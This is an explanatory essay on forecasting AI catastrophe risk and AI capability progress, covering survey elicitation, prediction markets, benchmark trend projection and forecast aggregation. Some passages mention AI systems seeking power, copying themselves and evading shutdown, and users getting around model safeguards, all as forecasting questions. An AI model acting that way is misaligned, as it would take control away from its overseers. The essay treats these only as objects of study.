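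The AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000, although nothing about AI had changed. Neither estimate is very reliable. The higher one may come from people who wanted to say "very unlikely" and wrote a small whole percentage. The lower one makes human extinction by AI a third as likely as a given baby becoming president, which would take extraordinary confidence about the rest of the century. The examples may have pulled the answers too low. Because the follow-up introduced odds and examples together, we can't tell which had the larger effect.

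The experiment involved only the public. In the discussion under the announcement, an employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and among experts, who mostly had firm views already. That is plausible, but another commenter pointed out that the effect could be far smaller than a factor of 600,000 and still be large. If the format changed superforecasters' answers by a factor of 10, their 0.38% could equally have been 0.04%.

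Other formats have their own problems. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get probabilities from medical specialists for a model of oesophageal cancer, which is rare in the Netherlands. When the specialists marked their answers on a line, they seemed to space the marks to look neat. They found it too hard to picture a hundred patients with a particular set of characteristics, because such patients are so rare. They also found comparisons with lotteries confusing and slow.

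Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute listed better methods for low probabilities among its forthcoming work. Researchers could test a method on rare events that are numerous enough to count. If 10,000 events each have a 0.1% chance, about 10 should happen, and if the chance is really 0.2%, about 20 should. Calibrated answers on such events would not show that a question format also works for extinction, but a format that fails on them would be hard to defend. A reader who finds a figure of 1% or 2% from a general survey should check whether respondents could easily give a smaller answer.

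### Errors in both directions

Rounding pushes estimates up. Someone who thinks in whole percentages and believes the chance is 0.1% has to choose between 0%, which sounds reckless, and 1%, which is ten times too high. Averaging can make the overestimate worse, because no estimate can be below zero but some can be far too high. If 95 people say 0.1% and five say 20%, the mean is 1.1%, but the median is still 0.1%.

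People may also overrate small chances, as traders seem to when they overpay for longshots. But the corrections from betting don't work for probabilities this small. The model of Kalshi trading shifts beliefs about 9% of the way to 50%, so a belief of 0% becomes 4.5%. Reversing that shift for the superforecasters' 2.13% would give a negative probability.

The absence of a catastrophe in AI's roughly seventy years as a field can lower forecasters' estimates of the risk. But in most of those years no program could have caused one, so the record is only weak evidence about the 2030s. It is even weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be alive to make a forecast if extinction had already happened.

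Expecting slow progress has the same effect. After the XPT, some participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters among them went from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters had given AGI by 2070 a chance of only 13%. That accounts for 0.13 × 1%, or 0.13 points of their 0.225%. The remaining 0.095 points must come from the other 87% of cases, which makes the risk without AGI by 2070 about 0.11%. If they had instead given AGI by 2070 an 80% chance, their overall figure would have been

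0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 0.11% = 0.82%

A reader who thinks the superforecasters predicted AGI far too late could reasonably multiply their risk estimate by three or four. This factor is approximate because medians from different questions may not be consistent with each other. Most of the disagreement would also remain, since even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters'.

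### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

Forecasters have made both kinds of error about AI and biology. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people will cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

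OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, though most participants had thought AI would not do so until after 2030. The AI Digest respondents had made a similar mistake when they doubted that OpenAI would raise its danger rating for weapons.

A second study suggests caution before concluding that the real risk was already 1.5%. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models available in summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

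| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory. The percentages probably represent about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, but its result is hard to reconcile with 27%. Forecasters had earlier underestimated AI, which passed a written test of expertise years before they expected. Someone who had seen only one of these studies would have corrected the risk estimate in only one direction.

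The second panel also estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Its median was 0.3%, the same as in the first study, even though the survey took place after o3's result and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. If the first panel's conditional forecast had been reliable, the second panel's median should have been closer to 1.5%. The panels had different members, and some in the second may not have known about o3. But people may also forecast a higher risk when they imagine a result than they do after it happens.

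Learning how the novices had done lowered the median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Their answers also moved closer together, unlike those in the XPT. They had a concrete result to discuss, which the XPT's participants lacked. But they also saw each other's forecasts, and that alone can narrow the range.

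Forecasters can also build a small probability from parts. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past attacks, expert judgment and comparable cases to estimate the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helped with planning an attack, the chance might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A critic can dispute that figure or any other part without rejecting the whole estimate.

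Small errors in the parts can add up, though. Hadshar quotes an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that multiplies four probabilities for events up to 2070:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.14

The product is the chance that AI systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage. It would be 6% if every factor were ten percentage points lower and 25% if every factor were ten points higher. Few people can claim to know such probabilities to within ten points.

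Forecasts of risk also depend on what society does. The biosecurity experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Two people can therefore give different figures because only one of them expects these protections.

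### Who chooses to answer

People who find AI catastrophe absurd rarely volunteer to spend months forecasting it. Suppose that in a field of 1,000 specialists, 100 put the risk at 20% and 900 put it at 0.5%. The median is 0.5% and the mean is 2.5%. If half of the worried specialists but only 5% of the others answer a survey, it gets 50 worried respondents and 45 unworried ones. The survey's median is 20% and its mean is 11%, even though everyone answered honestly.

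The XPT shows signs of such a selection. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Many people in that movement work on AI risk. Roughly half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement suggested that joining such a tournament is a stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who joined and stayed were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

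Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title on the kind of questions where assuming that little will change is usually right, which may select people who are slow to expect anything unprecedented.

Comparing the LEAP panel with the XPT suggests how much the choice of experts can matter. LEAP's organizers picked experts for their standing. In May and June 2026, those experts gave an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The XPT's experts had said 12% by 2100, even though AI was far less capable in 2022. Opinions may have changed since, but LEAP probably also recruited less worried people.

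Survey organizers can check for nonresponse bias by comparing the estimates of people who accepted the first invitation with those of people who needed reminders or more money. If the reluctant group gives lower estimates, the people who never answered would probably have given even lower ones.

### Why a market cannot price extinction

A market doesn't avoid this problem, even though skeptics can make money from worried traders. Nobody can collect on a contract that pays out if humanity dies out, so a trader who cares only about profit would pay nothing for Yes, whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 50%.

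Interest makes the price even less informative. At 4% a year, a dollar paid at the end of 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents at the end of 2026. If the exchange pays no interest, even someone certain that humanity will survive would pay at most 5.5 cents for No. A rational trader would therefore have no reason to correct a Yes price anywhere from zero to 94.5 cents.

A contract on a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity is a little better than one on extinction, since most people would still be alive. But the exchange might not be open, and money might buy less. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, a 50% chance that the exchange pays out afterwards, and a dollar that would then be worth half as much, a Yes share that pays $1 is worth only 1.25 cents.

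Points on a forecasting platform have the same defect. A forecaster can't lose points by saying 0% on a question about extinction, because nobody would be left to score the answer if extinction happened. Saying 5% loses about 0.05 points on a logarithmic score if humanity survives. Even so, Hadshar lists a Metaculus figure of 1.9% for extinction by AI before 2100. Metaculus users evidently had motives other than points, such as honesty or a wish to warn people, and those motives may affect the figure in ways nobody can measure.

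Two people can get around the missing payout by settling in advance. The doubter pays now, and the believer repays a larger sum later if the world is still there. Suppose the doubter pays $100 today and repayment is due in ten years. At 4% interest, $100 would grow to $148 by then. A doubter who puts the risk at 0.4% expects to gain from any repayment above $148.60. A believer who puts it at 20% will promise up to $185, because she sees only an 80% chance of having to pay. Both expect to gain from any repayment between those two figures.

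Such bets can show that someone who claims a 20% risk is sincere, but they can't measure a small risk. Raising the interest rate from 4% to 4.5% increases the fair repayment from $148 to $155, as much as raising the risk of catastrophe from zero to nearly 5% would. A 5% chance that the believer goes bankrupt has the same effect. Prepaid bets also attract people who need cash now, whatever they think about AI.

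### Nearer events, conditions and other people's answers

Forecasters can instead answer questions about smaller disasters, which would leave people alive to score the forecasts. LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. The experts' forecasts therefore imply about a 16% chance of such an event by then, which is high enough that we could learn something from the outcomes of several similar questions.

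Learning whether a faulty system causes 50 deaths would teach us less about catastrophe, because such a system may have little in common with whatever could kill a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people. Experts and superforecasters also largely agree on how likely the smaller event is, so its outcome can't show which group to believe about the larger one.

Karger's project looked for near-term questions that would settle the argument. Learning the answer to the best one by 2030 would close the 25-point gap by only about one point on average. One question was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The skeptics said a yes would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave a yes only a 1% chance. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate only to about 0.09% after a no.

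One of the XPT's questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, has a similar imbalance. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by a factor of nine, while a no would favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

Conditional questions show what an estimate depends on. In LEAP, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. "Slow" means AI is still only a capable assistant, and "rapid" means it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A reader with a firm view on progress can start from the matching figure. The 10% figure already assumes rapid progress, so it should not be raised to correct for forecasters having underestimated AI.

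The fivefold difference also doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by 80%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, illustrates the problem with an election. A bad economy may help the opposition win and then continue after the vote, so "if they win, the economy will be bad" can be true even if their policies do no harm. Similarly, rapid progress may be more likely in a world where companies race and governments don't intervene, and those conditions might be dangerous at any speed.

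Reciprocal scoring rewards people for accurately predicting other people's forecasts, which organizers can check at once. The XPT used it for all questions beyond 2030, asking participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of what other experts and superforecasters would say. The idea is that a careful forecaster who expects others to be careful too will predict their answer by working out the right one.

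In the XPT, the best scorers gave lower probabilities of extinction by AI before 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts. Hadshar cites evidence that people who score well also forecast well in the short run, but notes that nobody knows whether they also do so in the long run.

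A good reason for doubt is that superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may simply have known what their friends would say. The method also rewards shared mistakes. If the true risk is 5% and everyone else will say 0.4%, someone who knows the truth scores best by predicting 0.4%. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. That mistake about other people is weak evidence that they were also wrong about AI.

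In September 2026, the institute took the median of four leading AI models' forecasts and got a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times those of LEAP's experts. The forecasts also varied between models. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. AI models, like superforecasters, have done well on ordinary forecasting questions, but nobody has tested either on events like these, so that success may not carry over. The models have also learned from what people have written about AI risk, so a model's forecast that matches a worried expert's is hardly independent confirmation.

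### Reading a range of 0.4% to 10%

The XPT superforecasters estimated a 0.4% chance that AI causes extinction this century, while the LEAP experts estimate a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe in the same period if AI progress is rapid. Much of the gap disappears when the questions match. For a catastrophe by 2100, with no condition on the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters said 2.13% and LEAP's experts say 5%.

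A looser definition can widen the gap just as easily. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or certain other harms. On average, its experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current trends continue. LEAP's experts gave a chance of only 0.3% by the same year, but both figures can be right because LEAP asked about the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

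Matching the questions doesn't remove real disagreement, such as that between 0.1% and 25% in Karger's project. The range of 0.4% to 10% shows where some groups' medians fell. It is not a confidence interval, and the true chance could be outside it. Correcting for longshot bias would lower both ends, and correcting for the tendency to expect slow progress would raise them, but the evidence for both corrections comes from events very unlike extinction. It is more honest to quote the figures unadjusted and to state the outcome, the date, the condition and who gave them.

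Credentials alone are also not a good enough reason to pick a group. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Part of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is whether it is more like nuclear proliferation or border changes.

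Some decisions don't require choosing between estimates of the risk. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, it would save an expected 328,000 lives if the risk is 0.4%, at about $30,000 each, and 8.2 million if the risk is 10%, at about $1,200 each. A government willing to spend $10 million to save a life should fund the measure in either case. Similarly, when the XPT's two groups divided an extra $10,000 among different threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share.

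A measure with the same effect could instead cost $10 trillion, perhaps because it delays useful technology for years. It would then cost about $30 million per life saved if the risk is 0.4% and $1.2 million if the risk is 10%, so the same government should reject it at the low end of the range and accept it at the high end. The decision changes at a risk of about 1.2%, and no forecast has yet been published that is accurate enough to show whether the true risk is above or below that level.

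## Make a new forecast of AI progress

Forecasters have much more evidence for predicting an AI test score or an AI company's revenue than for judging a small chance of catastrophe, because scores and revenue have a history. Extending the past trend is a good starting point, and individual forecasters in the XPT did no better than a simple trend formula. But the forecast depends heavily on where the trend starts and on whether the old and new figures measure the same thing. The FrontierMath benchmark illustrates both problems.

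### Get the current value

The best FrontierMath score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had reached about 24%. The record was 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. These scores come from different versions of the test and different testers, so they don't form a single series.

OpenAI measured the 24% itself, on 180 problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured the 40.7% on 290 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have given o3 better tools or more computing time. In November 2025, Epoch AI also let models write and read ten times as much text per problem, because many were reaching the previous limit.

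The 94% comes from a corrected test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the main set and removed five more. Older models do much better on the corrected problems than on the originals: o3 scores 33% (Epoch AI, *o3*), and OpenAI's December 2025 model scores 67% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.2*).

In both cases, the score on the old version was roughly 60% of the score on the new one. We would expect this if models got no credit on the flawed problems, since about 57% of the problems were sound. By the same ratio, a score of 94% on the new version would have been about 55% on the old one. The last scores on the old version fit this estimate. GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 50% in March 2026 (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

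### Choose a starting point and a scale

A score can't rise by the same number of points every year, because it can't pass 100%. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a steady trend is more plausible on that scale:

log-odds of future score = log-odds of current score + yearly gain × years

The score rose from 24% in December 2024 to 40.7% a year later, a gain of 0.78 in log-odds (from −1.15 to −0.38). Nine more months at that pace would add 0.58, bringing the log-odds to 0.21 and the score to 55% in September 2026. If we start instead from the 2% record just before o3, only weeks earlier, the yearly gain is 3.52 and the projection is 91%.

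The 91% forecast was closer to 94% than the other projection was, but only by luck. It extends scores from the old version, on which September's best model would probably have scored about 55%, which matches the other projection. A fair comparison of the two forecasts uses the same version throughout.

| Version | Starting score | Score in December 2025 | Projection for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
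| Old | 24% (o3, measured by OpenAI, December 2024) | 40.7% | 55% |
| Old | 2% (record before o3) | 40.7% | 91% |
| Corrected | 33% (o3, dated to its announcement in December 2024) | 67% | 85% |
| Corrected | 33% (o3, dated to its release in April 2025) | 67% | 91% |
| Corrected | 15% (o1, an earlier OpenAI model, December 2024) | 67% | 93% |

On the corrected version, every starting point gives a projection within nine points of the result. The choice of starting point still matters, but much less than it seemed to when the scores came from different versions. Nobody could have made these projections at the end of 2025, because the corrections came six months later. A forecaster then could only have named the version in the forecast and allowed for the possibility that many problems were flawed.

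Starting a projection just before a sudden jump is risky because the projection then assumes more jumps of the same kind. In the AI Digest survey, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low before o3 and about 10 points too high after it, according to Epoch AI. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the survey had expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of 2025 and considered even 75% reasonable. The analyst attributes this overestimate partly to reading too much into o3. But GPT-5.2 solved 67% of the corrected problems, so the analyst may have judged AI's ability better than the official result suggests. When a jump is recent, it is safer to calculate one projection from before it and another from after it, and to treat the gap between them as part of the uncertainty.

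The choice of scale matters most for low and high scores. Todd says one of his mistakes was misunderstanding steady progress on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. On a log-odds scale, a step as large as 2% to 4% takes 10% to 18.5%, which is close to doubling. Log-odds also work for higher scores, where the same step takes 50% to 67% and doubling would give 100%. In the middle of the range, a straight line works about as well. Extending the rise from 24% to 40.7% in percentage points gives 53%, compared with 55% using log-odds, but extending the rise from 15% to 67% in percentage points gives an impossible 106%.

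Log-odds can also show whether two forecasts are consistent. In the summer of 2025, when the LEAP survey gave the current FrontierMath score as 19%, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The first forecast implies a gain in log-odds of about 0.5 a year, and the second implies about 1.1 a year after that. He was therefore predicting that progress would be about twice as fast after 2026. He may have had a reason, but someone who expects steady progress would need to change one of the two numbers.

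Revenue growth is better treated as multiplication, so an error in the starting figure carries through to the forecast. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion in 2025, but it reached about $30.5 billion. Reviewing her forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she concluded that she must have multiplied the survey's outdated starting figure by a growth rate. That figure explains about half of her error, as it does for the survey's median forecast.

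Cotra then forecast $110 billion for the end of 2026 and described this as roughly a fivefold increase. But $110 billion is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would be about $152 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion by July. Whichever figure she intended, converting a final forecast back into a growth rate helps check whether it still matches the reasoning.

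### Allow for a change of pace

Progress may not continue at its past pace. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Among models that don't, the highest score rose by about 6 points a year.

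Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old and new paces, which on this index would be 10 points a year. The record was about 143 in December 2024, so a halfway forecast for June 2026 would have been 157. The faster pace gives 163, and the actual record was 162.5, so the halfway forecast would have been too low by about four months of progress. The close fit of the faster pace is unsurprising because Epoch AI estimated it from the same data.

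A forecast halfway between the two paces was reasonable in early 2025 if both seemed equally likely. But its range needs to be wide enough to include both, and the forecaster should shift weight toward one of them as results come in. A change of pace is more believable if it appears in separate measures and has a known cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by about 40% in October 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and AI companies put more effort into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that.

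The same question has come up again. The record on the index was still 162.5 in the summer of 2026 and has since reached 173, a gain of more than 10 points in under six months. For December 2027, a forecaster could project the following:

| Pace from now on | Points per year | Record in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning models | 6 | 179 |
| Since September 2024 | 14 | 187 |
| Since June 2026 | about 21 | 194 |

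The middle figure is a sensible central forecast, because half a year is short and could contain one unusual jump. But 194 deserves more weight than 179, because the most recent change was upward and a return to the pace before reasoning models would require some new obstacle. Small differences on this index mean little, because Epoch AI revises old scores as it adds data. For example, it has raised GPT-5.2's score from 153 to 155.

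Forecasters can also overestimate the speed of AI progress. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, made dated numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's own review, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Company valuations also rose more slowly than predicted, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher, at about $20 billion compared with a predicted $18 billion.

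The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged by category. Giving each prediction equal weight would have raised the figure to 75% (mean) or 84% (median). One result also depends on which forecast curve is used. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' central forecast, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published in a graph by mistake.

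Dividing a scenario's waiting times by the measured pace of progress, as a share of the predicted pace, gives adjusted dates. *AI 2027* placed the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, 21 months becomes 32, so the rise would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The authors then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. By November 2026, they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the February correction, based on less than a year of results, may have been in the wrong direction.

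Cotra also erred in the opposite direction from Todd, overestimating almost every benchmark in the AI Digest survey except FrontierMath. AI Futures Project staff did well in the same survey, but their worst forecasts, on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, were also too high. So forecasters learn more about which way to adjust from their own past errors than from someone else's.

### When to expect slower change

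Progress often slows as a score approaches its maximum, but the maximum may be well below 100%. If a tenth of the problems on a test are broken, the highest legitimate score is about 90%, and forecasters can divide scores by 0.9 before converting them to log-odds. SWE-bench Verified seems to have such a limit. Anthropic's best model of late 2025 scored 77% in Epoch AI's own runs, and the record there is now only 83%. On the corrected FrontierMath, by contrast, AI scores rose from 67% to 94% in nine months. A high score alone is therefore a weak reason to predict a slowdown, and the number of faulty problems matters more.

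Some benchmarks have a maximum score above 100%. On RE-Bench, human experts score about 1 and the theoretical maximum is about 1.82, yet some AI Digest respondents forecast scores above that maximum, apparently without having checked it.

Public opinion has changed more slowly than AI itself. When the AI Futures Project (2026) graded *AI 2027* again in August, the largest error it found was in how prominent an issue AI would become with the public. Cotra and the median AI Digest respondent also overestimated this for 2025. A forecaster can start from the latest poll and allow for a small rise, with some chance of a large one. Cotra, for example, gave a median forecast of 2%, up from 1%, for the share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 7%.

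Governments can also be slower than a scenario assumes. In *AI 2027*, China merges its main AI projects by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project sees no sign that this has happened. For questions with strict criteria, it is better to forecast when AI will have the ability and then add time for testing and publication than to forecast slower progress in the ability itself.

### Widen the range

A range based only on the scatter around a trend is too narrow, because it assumes the trend will continue. One remedy is to vary the pace. Starting from 67% on the corrected FrontierMath in December 2025, progress at the pace since o1 would reach 93% in September 2026. Half that pace would reach 84%, and one and a half times that pace would reach 97%. The range extends further below 93% than above it, as it should near the top of the scale.

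How often a forecaster's past ranges contained the result shows how much wider new ones should be. The AI Digest respondents' 80% ranges for revenue contained the result only 58% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, such ranges have to be 1.6 times as wide to contain it 80% of the time. Suppose a forecaster expects revenue of $120 billion, with an 80% range of $80 billion to $180 billion. Each end differs from the $120 billion forecast by a factor of 1.5. Raising that factor to the power of 1.6 gives 1.9, so the widened range is $63 billion to $230 billion.

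That correction is only a rough guide, because all the respondents forecast the same revenue figure, so one surprise made many of them wrong at once. Twenty past forecasts on different subjects would be much better evidence. The Metaculus ranges examined in 2021 were far too narrow, so the AI Digest respondents' good record on benchmarks may not carry over to other groups.

Unknown problems with a model can make its dates too early or too late, so they are a reason to extend both ends of a forecast's range rather than move the whole forecast later. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project distrusted an earlier model that predicted a superhuman AI programmer by December 2028, so he moved his own median to 2030. In August 2026 he still thought the later date looked better. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected a system even more capable than a superhuman programmer in 2027.

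Another member of the group lowered the model's chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. This leaves more room for long delays. A forecaster who wanted to allow equally for unexpectedly fast progress would also raise the probabilities for the earliest dates.

### Set a date to revisit the forecast

A forecast should come with a date for checking it, or it will become stale. How long to wait depends on how soon the possible trends can be told apart. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a trend of 6 points a year and one of 14 differ by only two points after three months. Epoch AI's margin of error for a leading model is about three points either way, so a check that early would mostly pick up noise. The gap grows to four points after six months and eight after a year.

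The forecaster should record the starting value, growth rate and test version, so that a later miss can be traced to one of them. They should also use the same list of measures at each check. The AI Futures Project's estimate of the pace relative to *AI 2027* rose from about 65% in February to between 70% and 90% in August, but the group had dropped some older predictions between the two estimates, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. That change may explain part of the apparent speedup. A correction to the test, such as the one to FrontierMath in June, is a reason to redo the forecast at once.

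## Correct and combine published forecasts

Readers who rely on published forecasts usually find several that disagree, and the known biases can call for opposite corrections. For example, if a contract on a difficult AI benchmark costs 5 cents, the usual longshot corrections lower the probability to between 2% and 4%, but the record of past forecasts of AI capabilities is a reason to raise it.

### Which correction applies

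The longshot correction is for traded prices. Traders' preference for long odds, thin trading and the interest forgone on staked money can distort a price, but they don't affect a panel whose members just state a number. Averaged forecasts can still lean toward Yes, as Yang found on Metaculus.

The capability correction is for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, especially those a broad panel makes more than a year ahead. It shouldn't be applied to every AI forecast, since Epoch AI found that most one-year benchmark forecasts in the AI Digest survey were fairly accurate.

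| Forecast | Longshot correction | Capability correction |
|---|---|---|
| Low price on a product launch next month | Lower slightly, unless insiders seem to be buying | None |
| Low price on a benchmark score more than a year away | Lower slightly | Raise slightly |
| Broad panel's forecast of the same score | None | Raise |
| Forecast of next year's score by people who follow AI closely | None | None |
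| Low price on high unemployment or a shift in public opinion | Lower slightly | None |

Both corrections apply in the second row, but applying both at full strength is unjustified. It assumes that traders underestimate AI as much as survey respondents did and overpay for AI longshots as much as for other longshots. Nobody appears to have tested either assumption. With thousands of settled contracts on AI capabilities, a single correction would be enough, because the share of 5-cent contracts that paid out would reflect every reason for the price to be wrong, from gambling to underestimating AI. Without such a record, a reader has to guess that correction from contracts on other subjects and from surveys in which nobody traded.

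The result would also depend on the order of the two corrections. Le's average slope of 1.32 turns 5% into 2.0%, and doubling the odds then gives 3.9%. Doubling the odds before applying the slope gives 4.9%. Both results are close to 5%, so the uncorrected price is a reasonable central estimate. But the uncertainty is large, because the slope alone gives 2.0% and doubling the odds alone gives 9.5%.

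### Averaging log-odds

To combine several forecasts, one can convert each probability to log-odds, average them and convert back:

L = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n, where L₁ to Lₙ are the log-odds of the n forecasts

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Averaging forecasts in log-odds gives very low probabilities more influence than an ordinary average does. For forecasts of 1% and 20%, the ordinary average is 10.5% and the log-odds average is 4.8%. The lower figure is better if the person who said 1% knows something important, such as that nobody plans to run the test before the deadline, but worse if that person was careless. A single forecast of 0% makes the combined forecast 0% whatever everyone else says, so zeros need to be raised to a small minimum probability or checked with whoever gave them.

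To show how much an ordinary average gains, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give an exact identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

Suppose two people forecast 10% and 30%, and the event doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, an average of 0.05. Averaging their forecasts gives 20%, which has a squared error of 0.04. The difference, 0.01, is the squared distance of each forecast from 20%. Because a squared distance can't be negative, the averaged forecast never has a larger squared error than the individual forecasts do on average, but it can easily have a larger one than the best of them, as it does here.

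Adding weak forecasters can cancel the gain from combining forecasts. In FutureEval, a Metaculus tournament series, AI forecasters (bots) compete with each other and with professional forecasters. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the best bot scored 4.5 points per question below the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots were only about 2 points behind, but teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best bots were 0.26 points behind as a team, while a team of all 274 was 12.08 points behind. These teams used medians for yes-or-no questions, so taking a median is not enough protection against many poor forecasts.

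Less evidence supports averaging log-odds in particular. Le cites a model by Satopää and colleagues that combines forecasts on this scale, but it is unclear whether log-odds averages are more accurate than medians for AI milestones. With only a few sources, the choice of which to include usually matters more than how they are averaged.

### Extremizing

An average can be too close to 50% when forecasters hold different information. Suppose two people both start from 50%, and each finds a separate clue that triples the odds. Both forecast 75%, so their average is also 75%. But the two clues together multiply the odds by nine, so the probability should be 90%. Extremizing corrects for this by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor k above 1. Here k should be 2. If both people had found the same clue, k should be 1, because the second forecast would add no information.

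The usual formula assumes that everyone started from 50%, which is often wrong for unlikely events. A more general version is

L* = B + k(L − B)

where B is the log-odds of the shared starting point. Suppose two forecasters both say 15%, with separate evidence, so that k is 2.

| Shared starting point | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 5% | 37% |

If both forecasters started from 5%, each has found evidence that the event is more likely, and the usual extremizing formula lowers their combined forecast when it should raise it. For new AI milestones, it is rarely clear what probability forecasters started from, which is a strong reason not to extremize low probabilities.

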